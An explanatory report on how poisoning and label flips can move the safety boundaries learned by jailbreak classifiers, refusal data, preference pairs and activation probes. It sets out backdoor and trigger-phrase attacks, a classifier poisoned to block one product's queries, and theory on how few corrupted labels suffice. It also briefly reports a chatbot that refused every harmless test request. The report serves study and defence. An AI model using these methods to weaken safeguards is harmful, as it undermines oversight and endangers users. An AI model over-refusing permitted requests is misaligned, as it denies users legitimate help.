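# Attacks on the Small Label Sets That Define Learned Safety Boundaries

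## What is a learned safety boundary, and how can its labels be attacked?

A learned safety boundary is the line that a trained AI system draws between inputs or outputs it treats as safe and those it treats as unsafe. Developers collect examples, people or other models label them, and a training procedure finds a rule that fits the labels. Someone who can corrupt a few of the labels may be able to move the line. Security researchers use the term poisoning for corrupting training data to change what a model learns. The practice is older than chatbots built on large language models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

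*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on a classifier that decides which requests a chatbot should block. The researchers trained it on 6,000 requests, half of them jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safeguards) labeled "unsafe" and half ordinary user queries labeled "safe". They then put at most about 60 harmless queries, all mentioning ChatGPT, into the unsafe half. The resulting classifier blocked 95% of harmless queries about ChatGPT, but fewer than 12% of those about the rival products Claude and Gemini. Such an error could lose a company a good deal of business before anyone traced it to the training data. The researchers also produced the opposite, more dangerous error: a classifier that let most harmful requests through if they mentioned a subject the attacker had chosen.

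### Where labels draw the line

Chatbots acquire their first safety boundary in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example responses. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that showed the model how to refuse a harmful request. The response serves as the label. Training makes the model more likely to give the response paired with each prompt, so an attacker who replaces a refusal with a helpful answer in effect relabels the request as acceptable.

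Developers then usually refine the chatbot on preference pairs, each of which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these pairs to train a reward model that scores responses, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model.

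Many companies put a further check around the chatbot. A safety classifier is a separate model that marks prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The classifier built at Anthropic and described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) relies on exchanges between user and assistant, each with a single label, harmful or not. A safety probe, a small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations, does the same job with less computation. These activations are numbers the chatbot already computes as it processes text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts with yes-or-no labels for cyberattack content, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

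Robots learn boundaries this way when the constraint is hard to write as an equation. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a robot handling a bag of Skittles had to avoid spilling them, and its learned filter overrode a human operator who tried to pull the bag up sharply. *AnySafe* (2025) describes how such a filter works. Each observation has a failure or no-failure label, a classifier learns to tell the two apart, and another component estimates how close the robot is to a failure it can no longer avoid. Other methods infer the constraint from how experts behave. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains a classifier to separate the states an expert visits from those a learned controller visits. This method needs no hand labeling, but a dishonest demonstration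 would have the same effect as a false label.

Some labels affect a probe's boundary much more than others. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built training sets of up to a million labels from pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the harmful request asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless one asks the same about stage money. The probe has to separate the two. These are boundary-defining examples, which lie close enough to the boundary that changing their labels moves it. A soup recipe lies far from the boundary, so its label has little effect on where the probe separates counterfeiting from harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues point out that cybersecurity has many close cases because attackers' requests closely resemble defenders' requests.

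### What one preference label does

For preference pairs the effect of a single label can be worked out on paper. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y_w$ the response that the label marks as better (the winner) and $y_l$ the other one (the loser). The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, gives the winner a score $r_w$ and the loser a score $r_l$, and sets the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to

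$$\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}} = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A reward model learns its scores by making the labels in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula.

DPO puts the chatbot's own probabilities where the scores were. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, appears in Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, and in a shorter notation it is

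$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\log \sigma(\beta \log\rho_w - \beta\log\rho_l)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The model being trained has adjustable parameters $\theta$ and assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to response $y$. A fixed reference model, normally the chatbot before preference training, assigns the same response probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Dividing the first probability by the second gives $\rho_w$ for the winner and $\rho_l$ for the loser. The positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference. The logarithms are natural.

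Suppose $x$ asks for help with a crime, $y_w$ is a refusal, $y_l$ is a helpful answer, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Suppose also that the model being trained gives the refusal twice the probability that the reference model does, and gives the helpful answer half the probability that the reference model does. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then 0.5 × ln 2 − 0.5 × ln ½, or about 0.69, so the probability of the recorded preference is 2/3 and the loss on this pair is about 0.41.

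Flipping the label leaves both texts unchanged, but the recorded preference now has a probability of 1/3, and the loss rises to 1.10. How strongly a pair pushes the model is proportional to the probability the model gives to the opposite label. That probability is 1/3 under the correct label and 2/3 under the false one, so the false label pushes the model towards compliance twice as hard as the correct one pushed it towards refusal. The imbalance grows with training, because a correct label barely changes a model that already refuses reliably, while a false one changes it a lot. But the two pushes always add up to the same total. Yang and colleagues use this fact, for a simple class of models, to compute before training how much each possible flip could matter.

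One false pair will seldom decide anything where many correct pairs cover similar requests. Where few do, it might.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

Every large label set contains mistakes, and learning algorithms tolerate them rather well. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) models the simplest kind, in which each label flips with the same probability, below one half, regardless of the example. If that probability is 10%, a rule that is truly wrong on 5% of cases will disagree with 14% of the noisy labels, and a rule that is truly wrong on 20% will disagree with 26%. The better rule still disagrees with fewer labels, so a learner with enough examples will find it.

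According to Diochnos, poisoning differs from noise in that the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt and works within a budget set in advance. The choice of examples causes most of the damage. Diochnos also considers an adversary who can act only on examples selected by a coin flip, but can decide whether to flip each of their labels. A learner needs no more examples against that adversary than against the coin alone. An adversary who chooses the examples, however, can produce a catastrophically bad rule with a fairly modest budget. In the classifier from the opening, sixty random errors among 6,000 requests would be spread across every subject people ask about, and correct labels would outnumber them nearly everywhere, whereas sixty errors about one product may be most of the evidence the classifier gets about that product.

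Honest labelling errors can follow a pattern. Labellers probably err most often on close cases, and a badly worded instruction can make them all err in the same direction, but nobody is steering those errors towards a goal. For deliberate errors, Yang and colleagues write the attack budget as $K$, the largest number of labels the attacker is assumed able to change. Their attacker picks any set of at most $K$ preference pairs and swaps the winner and loser in each.

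### What the attacker can touch

A label flip reverses an example's label but leaves the example unchanged, so anyone who inspects the texts or images will find nothing odd. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) also notes this advantage. An attacker who can inject examples has more freedom because they write both the text and the label.

An attacker may also control the texts while someone else attaches the labels. NIST calls this clean-label poisoning and gives the example of malware analysis, where anyone can submit a file and antivirus software then labels it. Despite the name, the labels can be wrong. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the attacker never touched a label, yet harmless queries were labeled "unsafe" because the system gave that label to everything it generated from a submitted jailbreak.

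A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a chosen word or pattern. Attackers can create one through different kinds of access. Usually they add the trigger to some training examples and change those examples' labels, but changing labels alone can be enough. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) reproduced an attack called FLIP on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The attacker first trains models on images that contain the trigger, then searches for label changes on clean images that make a new model's training follow the same path. Although none of the new model's training images contained the trigger, changing 1,500 of their 50,000 labels, or 3%, made the model assign 99.7% of trigger-bearing images from one class to another class that the attacker had picked.

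| Attack | Changes labels? | Changes texts or images? | Needs a trigger at the time of use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flip | yes | no | no |
| Injected example | yes | yes | no |
| Clean-label poisoning | no | yes | only if it plants a backdoor |
| Backdoor, usual form | yes | yes | yes |
| Backdoor through labels alone | yes | no | yes |

Terminology varies between papers. Sanderson and colleagues describe their attacks as label flipping, although they also add a trigger phrase to the prompt. In this report's terms, those attacks are backdoors that change both labels and texts.

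### How to measure an attack

The poisoning rate is the corrupted share of a dataset, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which dataset is meant. Sanderson and colleagues corrupted 90 examples, which made up 2% of their refusal examples but about 0.4% of the whole fine-tuning set. The number of corrupted examples can also overstate how many submissions an attacker needs. In the ChatGPT case, the 1% rate required only about 18 submissions because the system generated roughly three training examples from each one.

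The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker gets the intended behaviour. With those 90 corrupted examples, it exceeded 90% on harmful prompts that contained the trigger and stayed near zero on harmful prompts without it. Later preference training on clean data reduced the rate on prompts with the trigger to near zero too. A success rate should be compared with the error rate of a model trained on correct labels. Dey and Islam found that such a model already mistook 6.1% of trigger-bearing dogs for cats, but only 0.1% of trucks for deer. A 6% success rate would therefore be ordinary confusion for dogs and cats, but a sign of attack for trucks and deer.

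Two error rates matter for classifiers and probes. The false positive rate is the share of safe items marked unsafe, and the false negative rate is the share of unsafe items marked safe. A probe produces a score, and its developers choose the threshold above which the score counts as unsafe. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. Kramár and colleagues set theirs by minimizing a weighted sum of both errors, with the heaviest weight on false positives for ordinary requests. Developers can tolerate few false positives. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier system's refusal of 0.38% of real traffic limited its use, and they reduced the figure to 0.05%. An attacker who wants a safeguard switched off may therefore only need to raise its false positive rate slightly.

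### Why accuracy can look normal

Average accuracy weights every test case equally, so a classifier can fail on a small group of cases with little effect on its average. If one query in 200 concerns a certain company, and a classifier goes from blocking none of those queries to blocking 95% of them, its overall accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point. A backdoor can leave accuracy unchanged, because no ordinary test case contains the trigger. Researchers therefore measure attack success separately from ordinary accuracy. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, counts successes only on inputs with the trigger and checks accuracy only on inputs without it. According to NIST, standard performance metrics usually reveal an attack that degrades a model overall, whereas targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against.

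Some attacks also worsen a classifier's ordinary performance, which makes them easier to detect. The FLIP backdoor lowered ordinary accuracy by about three points. When Huang and colleagues targeted single exam subjects, such as law or econometrics, the classifier wrongly blocked an average of 78% of questions in the target subject, but also 4.7% in the others, where a clean classifier blocked almost none. An operator used to refusing one request in 2,000 would notice a jump of that size. To notice a smaller one, a defender needs a reliable baseline. A team that has only trained on the corrupted labels has no clean model to compare against, and if its test labels came from the same source, the displaced boundary may be scored as correct.

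## How few labels do safety boundaries rest on?

Developers seldom publish how many expert labels a deployed safeguard relies on. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) gives Google's count for a classifier of unsafe advertisements. Google replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with 250 to 450 from experts, and a 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with the experts improved by 55–65%. The experts worked in five or six rounds and concentrated on examples near the decision boundary, where the model struggled. Google reports that its production systems use up to 10,000 times fewer labels with no loss of quality.

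This saves the experts' time because nearly every example they see helps define the boundary. It may also help an attacker, because a set of 400 hard cases contains few correct labels to contradict a false one. This second point is an inference, since Google's results come from honest labels. Other safety classifiers train on millions of examples, though those examples can come from far fewer human decisions.

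### What a few hundred labels teach a probe

Wu and Wei measured how probes improve with more labels. Their six datasets cover false statements, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), policy violations, harmful requests, similar requests wrapped in jailbreaks, and harmful instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. They trained probes on 20 language models from five families, using 32 to a million labels and repeating each run three times. One type of probe reads a single layer at the last token (word fragment) of the prompt. The other, based on a design by Cunningham and colleagues, reads every layer at every token.

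They define probe error as the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen safe example a higher "unsafe" score than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. With unlimited labels, the error settles at a floor that depends on the size of the model being monitored:

$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. For the all-layer probe, the task of spotting false statements and the Qwen2.5 family of models, $A$ is 0.15 and $\alpha$ is 0.22, so doubling the model's size lowers the floor by about 14%. With $D$ labels, the error is the floor plus whatever part of the distance from guessing the probe has yet to cover:

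$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

The constant $B$ is 3,400 for this family and task. For a model with 72 billion parameters, the floor is 0.15 × 72^(−0.22), or about 0.059, and $\sqrt{N}$ is about 8.5. At 400 labels, the fraction on the right is 3,400 / (3,400 + 3,394), or about one half, which gives an error of 0.28. At 10,000 labels, the fraction falls to 0.039 and the error to 0.076. The first 400 labels remove about 0.22 from the error, and the next 9,600 remove about 0.20.

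The formula puts the halfway point for this model near 400 labels. When Wu and Wei fitted the model's learning curve separately, they found it near 240, compared with about 8,200 for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters. The two estimates differ because the formula uses a single $B$ for all seven sizes, and the halfway points do not fall smoothly as model size increases. The 7-billion-parameter model needed 2,100 labels, while the 3-billion one needed only 980. The largest model's measured error was 0.20 with about 480 labels, where the formula gives 0.26. The formula is a planning tool, typically off by 0.03 and at worst by 0.115.

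Other combinations need even fewer labels. The single-layer probe covered half the distance on the 72-billion-parameter model with about 15 labels, although the all-layer probe did better with thousands of labels. The all-layer probe also needs fewer labels on newer models. At 8 billion parameters, it reaches the halfway point with about 1,200 labels on Qwen2.5 (2024) and about 140 on Qwen3.5 (2026).

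Half the possible improvement is still a long way from a usable safeguard, and how far depends heavily on the task. On the largest Qwen2.5 model, the all-layer probe needed these numbers of labels:

| Task | Labels for an error of 0.10 | Labels for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 120 | 790 |
| Sycophancy | 780 | 2,200 |
| Instructions hidden in an agent's data | 1,300 | 83,000 |
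| False statements | 2,900 | not reached with a million |
| Requests wrapped in jailbreaks | 20,000 | not reached with a million |
| Policy violations | 88,000 | not reached with a million |

A few hundred labels can therefore train a probe on a large model to recognise plainly worded harmful requests. They help much less with jailbreaks, which matter most to an attacker. Developers also need very few false alarms, which is a stricter requirement than a low average error. Wu and Wei worked mainly with base models, which have had no chatbot training, but their probes on chatbot versions of Qwen2.5 had lower errors at every size.

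The study did not test poisoning, so it did not measure the effect of a false label. Its formula does give the effect of one more correct label. For the largest model, one more label lowers the error by about 0.0003 at 400 labels and by about 0.0000016 at 10,000, some 170 times less. This suggests that a single label matters much more in the smaller set. But a false label is not the same as a missing one, and these figures are averages over randomly drawn examples, whereas an attacker would choose which examples to target. Large models learn faster from correct labels, but it is unclear whether they would also learn faster from false ones.

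Many public safety datasets require even less learning. Wu and Wei examined 14 of them with a 7-billion-parameter model, and on half of them 32 labels were enough to bring the all-layer probe's error to 0.10 or lower. So few labels suffice because the harmful examples use different vocabulary from the harmless ones, and a classifier that only counts which words appear can tell many of them apart. The remaining thousands of labels mostly give the probe redundant information.

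### Safeguards with a small human core

OpenAI described a safeguard with a few hundred human labels at its centre in 2024. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, had a language model grade a chatbot's responses during reinforcement learning. The grader estimates the probability that each of about 20 simple statements is true, for instance that the response contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. A weighted sum of those probabilities is then added to the score from an ordinary reward model:

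$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is one of the grader's probabilities, or a combination of several, and each $w_i$ is its weight. The researchers set the weights using 6,700 prompts, each with four machine-written responses ranked according to written rules. The human labels came from the researchers themselves, who labelled a "gold set" of 518 responses: 268 where the chatbot should comply, 132 where it should refuse outright and 118 where it should refuse with sympathy, as with requests about self-harm. They adjusted the grader's instructions by hand until the largest grader agreed with about 94% of these labels.

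The gold set also influenced the chatbot through the grader, which the researchers used to check the roughly 27,000 machine-written responses before using the best as examples for supervised fine-tuning. They also used the gold set to choose the thresholds for their automatic safety tests. A consistent error in those 518 labels could therefore have distorted both the chatbot and the measurement of its safety, although human evaluators and outside classifiers provided a separate check. A single false label would probably have had little effect, because the people adjusting the instructions could read every disagreement and had a fair chance of spotting it.

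The system also relied on human judgments beyond the 518 labels. The ordinary reward model learned from human comparisons of helpfulness, and a separate moderation model helped select the prompts. When Mu and colleagues instead trained a reward model directly on 518 human-rated responses, the chatbot was slightly worse at both avoiding unsafe content and answering harmless requests. They suspected that 518 examples were too few to teach it when to refuse.

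Even when trained on the full set of human ratings, covering all 6,700 prompts, the chatbot at first refused every harmless request in the test set. The ratings included too few examples in which refusing a harmless request received a low score, so the model never learned that refusing could be a mistake. Nobody had attacked the data, but this gap in one kind of label meant the researchers had to repair the dataset and train again.

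According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4 and planned to continue. OpenAI also cautioned that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight and amplify a grader's biases.

Image moderation can start from even fewer labels. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) builds guardrails for 11 policies, such as those on violence and deception, from 16 labelled images per policy, or 176 in all. A model captions each image, judges whether it breaks the policy and explains why. If the judgment matches the human label, the system stores the record as a precedent. If not, the model critiques and rewrites its caption, then tries again. For each new image, the system retrieves the most similar precedent and gives the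 model both.

With GPT-4o, precedents raised the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are truly violations with the share of violations caught, from 0.58 to 0.73. That is a useful gain, but it still left many errors. If a label were false, the model's correct judgment would count as a mistake. The model would then look for something it had missed, and if it changed its judgment, the database would gain a false precedent with a plausible rationale attached. The researchers did not test this, but it follows from the procedure.

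The smallest starting set comes from a robotics paper, *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024), which began with 10 safe and 10 unsafe traces, or recordings of a simulated robot's movements. The method estimates the unknown numbers in a safety rule whose form is given in advance, trains the robot to obey the rule, and collects labels on 50 new traces. It repeats these steps until enough of the new traces are safe. This took an average of 6 to 17 rounds depending on the task, for a total of about 320 to 870 labels. The method is meant to use labels from a human expert, but in these experiments a program computed every label from the true rule.

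For a simulated running robot, the only unknown was a speed limit. The method learned 3.35, while the true limit was 3.21. It chooses the limit that minimises the average of two error rates, the share of safe traces rejected and the share of unsafe traces accepted, so each of the first 20 traces accounts for 5% of that average. Any limit between the top speed of the fastest safe run and that of the slowest unsafe run fits the labels perfectly. Those two runs set the range, so removing the other 18 labels would not change it. If someone relabelled the slowest unsafe run as safe, only limits that allowed that run would still fit perfectly. New labels from later rounds could correct the error, unless the same person supplied those too.

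### How large datasets conceal small ones

A dataset's row count can greatly exceed the number of judgments behind it. For their policy-violation task, Wu and Wei turned 164,516 labelled items from four public moderation datasets into 1,535,252 training and test rows. They paired each item with every rule it broke and with one rule it did not break, then repeated each pair with several wordings of the rules. They used four wordings for the two datasets in NVIDIA's AEGIS collection, so one wrongly recorded violation there would put a false label on four rows.

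Their harmful-request dataset needed no new human labels. Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrote requests from public collections and wrote a harmless twin for each, producing about 1.05 million rows. Each sentence's label records whether it is the harmful or harmless one in its pair. The researchers then placed the same pairs inside jailbreak templates and simulated agent data to make two more datasets of about 2 million rows each. An automatic check flagged at least one label in 5.26% of the original pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed mild or unclear. The researchers kept those pairs, reasoning that a harmful request with one noun changed is still harmful. Any wrong labels among them would have been copied into the later datasets.

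Multiplying labels in this way is useful, and some defences depend on it. Rapid response, for example, generates new training examples from a few observed jailbreaks. But if a decision is wrong, every row derived from it will be wrong too, so a defender who wants to know how many labels an attacker must change should count independent decisions rather than rows.

| Safeguard or dataset | Labels at its core | Size after expansion, or what the labels replaced |
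|---|---|---|
| Google's advertisement classifier | 250–450 from experts | replaced about 100,000 crowd labels |
| OpenAI's rule-based rewards | 518 from researchers | about 27,000 machine-written responses |
| Image guardrails for 11 policies | 176 | one precedent at most per labelled image |
| Simulated robot constraints | 20 at first, about 320–870 by the end | no expansion |
| Policy-violation probe data | 164,516 items, labelled mostly by people | 1.5 million rows |
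| Harmful-request probe data | none made for the dataset | 1.05 million rows |

*Shieldstral* (2026) describes the largest collection here, about 54.1 million samples used to train a classifier with 3 billion parameters. Of these, 45.2 million came from public text datasets, 4.4 million were synthetic text and 4.5 million involved images. An operator writes the policy as a question, such as whether a message promotes violence, and the classifier returns a score between no and yes. During training, the same text appeared with many different questions, and the developers duplicated samples whose answer was "yes" to balance the two classes. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many labeling decisions people made, or how many people made them. The developers also used another language model to remove samples whose labels differed from its own. This would catch some crude label flips but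 might also discard correct labels on hard cases.

The operator's question affects every decision the classifier makes. Google uses a similar approach for some of its image moderation. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that matches advertisements against written descriptions of forbidden content, which people refine with the help of a language model. This avoids most of the labelling, but an attacker who could edit one of those descriptions would not need to change any labels.

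## How many labels must be corrupted, in principle?

Suppose a developer scores requests from 1 to 10 for harm. Requests scored 5 or lower are safe, and the rest are unsafe. The training set has one labelled request at each score, and the learner picks the cut that disagrees with the fewest labels. With correct labels, that cut lies between 5 and 6. If an attacker changes just one label, marking the request at 6 as safe, a cut between 6 and 7 fits every label, so the learner picks it and the classifier lets through every request scored 6.

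With five labels at each score, the attacker must flip three labels at score 6 to move the boundary. After two flips, the original cut disagrees with two labels and the attacker's cut with three, so the boundary stays put. A third flip reverses those numbers, and the boundary moves. Flipping two labels at 6 and one at 7 would not move it, and neither would flipping all five at 9. Moving the boundary far enough to let through everything up to score 8 takes eight flips among the fifteen labels at 6, 7 and 8.

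Random mistakes are much less dangerous than the attacker's three targeted errors. If each of the fifty labels had a 10% chance of being wrong, five would be wrong on average, but fewer than one in a hundred such datasets would have three or more errors at score 6.

### Malicious errors and random ones

Computer scientists worked out general limits of this kind in the 1980s. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that receives examples one at a time. Each time, with a fixed probability, an adversary replaces the honest example with any other, label included. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution of examples and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. If the learner must get its error below $\varepsilon$, and nothing restricts how the examples are distributed, the adversary's share $\eta$ has to satisfy

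$$\eta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For small errors, the right-hand side is almost equal to $\varepsilon$. A learner whose error rate must stay below 1% cannot tolerate even 1% of malicious examples.

An example shows why. Suppose 1% of all requests concern one kind of harm, and the learner cannot infer the right label for them from other requests. The adversary controls 99 of 10,000 examples and makes each one a request of this kind with the wrong label. About 1% of the 9,901 honest examples, or roughly 99, are requests of this kind with the right label. The learner sees about 99 labels each way and can only guess. Collecting more data at the same rate of corruption does not help, because 100,000 examples would contain about 990 of each. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* confirms that the limit holds for any sample size.

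An attacker who can choose which existing labels to flip needs even fewer, because each flip removes a correct label as well as adding a false one. In an uncorrupted set of 10,000, about 100 labels would concern this kind of harm, and flipping 50 of them would produce the same tie.

Learning can tolerate far more errors when they are random, and remains possible at any error rate below one half. At exactly one half, as Kearns and Li point out, the labels are coin tosses. Below that, a learner can compensate with more data. For the earlier two rules, which are truly wrong on 5% and 20% of cases, mislabeling 40% of examples at random shrinks the gap between them in the noisy data from 15 percentage points to 3, and a learner needs roughly 25 times as many examples to detect it reliably. Diochnos also shows how a learner can estimate an upper bound on the rate of random noise from a separate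 batch of examples. The method assumes random noise, so a defender cannot count on it against someone who chooses the errors.

Kearns and Li proved that, in several cases, a learner tolerates less malicious error when it sees only positive or only negative examples than when it sees both. A safety dataset that contains only violations may therefore be easier to corrupt. The malicious limit assumes the worst possible distribution of examples. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) shows that, on better-behaved data, a learner of linear classifiers can tolerate a fixed rate of malicious examples even when it needs a very small error.

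### The lethal dose

The malicious limit depends on how accurate the learner must be, but a related result uses the number of examples the task requires, which is more relevant to a developer with a small label set. If a learner needs $s$ clean examples, Kearns and Li's general method lets it cope with a malicious rate of roughly $\log(s)/s$, according to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025). For a task that needs 400 examples, that is about 1.5%. At this rate, about 1 in 400 random batches of 400 examples contains no corrupted example, so a learner can train on many batches and keep the rule that tests best. A task that needs more examples tolerates a lower rate, because larger batches are less likely to be clean.

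Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed that a similar relationship limits every possible defence. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which the best available learner can usually classify a given input correctly. Let $N$ be the number of examples the developer actually holds. The conjecture is that no defence can tolerate more than on the order of

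$$\frac{N}{n}$$

poisoned examples and still classify that input correctly. "On the order of" hides a constant factor that nobody knows in general. The attacker in the conjecture knows the distribution of clean data and can both insert and remove examples, so one label flip counts as two changes: removing the correct version and inserting the false one.

Suppose a task takes $n$ clean examples to learn, and $N/n$ of the $N$ training examples are poisoned. A random sample of $n$ will then contain one poisoned example on average, so the learner may not get enough clean data to learn the task. With 10,000 training examples, a task that needs 100 could tolerate about 100 poisoned ones, while a task that needs 2,500 could tolerate only about four.

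Wang and colleagues proved the relationship in three idealised settings. In the hardest, inputs have nothing in common and the learner can only memorise. If there are $m$ possible inputs, it needs on the order of $m$ examples to have a good chance of seeing any particular one. A dataset of size $N$ contains each input about $N/m$ times, and an attacker who corrupts those copies controls the learner's answer for that input. In the easiest, the learner knows exactly which inputs belong together and only has to learn each group's name. In the third, each class forms a round cloud of points with a bell-shaped density, and the learner must work out which cloud's centre is nearest to a given input.

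For everything else, including language models and real safety data, the relationship is a conjecture. Wang and colleagues support it with a more general argument. Suppose the same input should be labeled differently in two possible worlds whose data differ in only a small fraction $\delta$ of cases. A learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ examples to tell the worlds apart, and an attacker who alters about $\delta N$ examples can make one look exactly like the other. But some tasks may need many more examples, and for those the argument does not establish the conjectured limit.

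If the conjecture holds, a small label set for an easy task can be safer than a much larger one for a hard task. Wu and Wei's probe needed 120 labels for plainly worded harmful requests and 20,000 for jailbreaks to reach the same error. If those figures roughly approximate $n$, 1,200 labels for the plain requests give $N/n = 10$, while 100,000 for the jailbreaks give only 5. The comparison is crude because $n$ is defined for the best possible learner and for one input at a time. Even within one task, some inputs need more examples than others. Wang and colleagues note that models usually learn handwritten 1s more easily than 6s, 8s and 9s, and they expect the harder digits to be more vulnerable.

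Learning from fewer labels can therefore increase or reduce robustness. A better model that lowers $n$ makes an existing dataset more robust, but that gain disappears if the developer cuts the dataset in the same proportion, because $N/n$ is then unchanged. A dataset only just large enough for its task has almost no margin for corrupted labels. Wang and colleagues also argue that, if the conjecture is right, training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

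Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, object that $n$ is usually unknown and that the conjecture can greatly overstate the threat from an attacker who can only add examples. They ran the best available attacks of that kind on linear classifiers, each time adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data. Error rose by less than 4 percentage points on a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, by about 9 on one that tells dogs from fish, and by more than 30 on a spam filter. A classifier's accuracy before the attack did not predict how much accuracy it lost. In the robust datasets, the classes lay far apart and varied little internally, and the attacker could not make examples as extreme.

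This is concerning for safety data, where the disputed cases lie close together. But the attacks in that study were meant to increase errors of every kind, while someone attacking a safeguard may care about only one request.

### The fewest flips that change one decision

For a linear classifier, the number of label flips needed to change one decision has an exact definition. A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Many safety probes work this way, with a model's internal activations as the features. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can only flip labels and who knows that the victim will train a linear classifier, but not how.

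Write $x_i$ for the training examples, $y_i$ for their labels (+1 or −1), and $x_t$ for the input the attacker wants to receive label $y_t$. The robustness $r$ is the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and also gives $x_t$ the attacker's label. This is the same as

$$r = \min_{w,b}\ \big|\{i : \operatorname{sign}(w\cdot x_i+b)\neq y_i\}\big| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{sign}(w\cdot x_t+b)=y_t$$

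where $w$ holds the weights and $b$ sets the threshold. In other words, take every linear classifier that makes the desired mistake, and find the one that disagrees with the fewest original labels. Those are the labels to flip.

The definition requires only that such a classifier exists. The victim's training procedure may produce a different one, in which case $r$ flips will not be enough. An attack can also succeed with fewer. The opening example has five labels at each score, so $r$ is five for a request scored 6, because all five labels there must change before the new cut fits perfectly. A learner that simply minimises disagreements with the labels moves the cut after three flips.

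Finding $r$ exactly is hard. Gupta and colleagues proved that deciding whether it lies below a given number is NP-complete. Checking a proposed set of flips is quick, but a fast method for always finding the smallest set would also solve a large family of other difficult problems. Their proof starts from one of these, the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link.

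The construction turns each point in a graph into a training example labelled −1 and each link into an example labelled +1. A link's example has the features of its two endpoints plus one feature that all links share. The target has only the shared feature, and the attacker wants it labelled −1. The shared feature must then count against +1, so a link can keep its +1 label only if the attacker flips at least one of its endpoints to +1. The smallest attack therefore flips exactly the points in a smallest vertex cover, which for a triangle means two flips.

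The proof gives a defender little protection because it concerns the worst case and the exact minimum, and an attacker can succeed with a small set of flips that isn't the smallest possible. Gupta and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on the minimum with a program called RobustRange.

For the lower bound, the program divides the training data into parts, solves the problem exactly on each part and adds up the answers. A classifier that works for the whole dataset must disagree with at least the minimum number of labels in every part, so the sum cannot exceed $r$. The sum can be far below $r$, because a different classifier may achieve the minimum in each part. For the upper bound, the program adds copies of the target with the attacker's label until they outnumber the examples in the dataset. It then trains a classifier on the combined data and counts how many original labels the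 classifier gets wrong. Flipping those labels is one way to meet the definition, so $r$ cannot exceed that count.

In one case, the attacker wants a handwritten 0 to be read as a 4. The program found that flipping two of the 1,404 training labels for that pair of digits, both on other 0s, was enough to meet the definition.

Gupta and colleagues computed both bounds for every test input in 15 datasets. These are the averages for seven of them:

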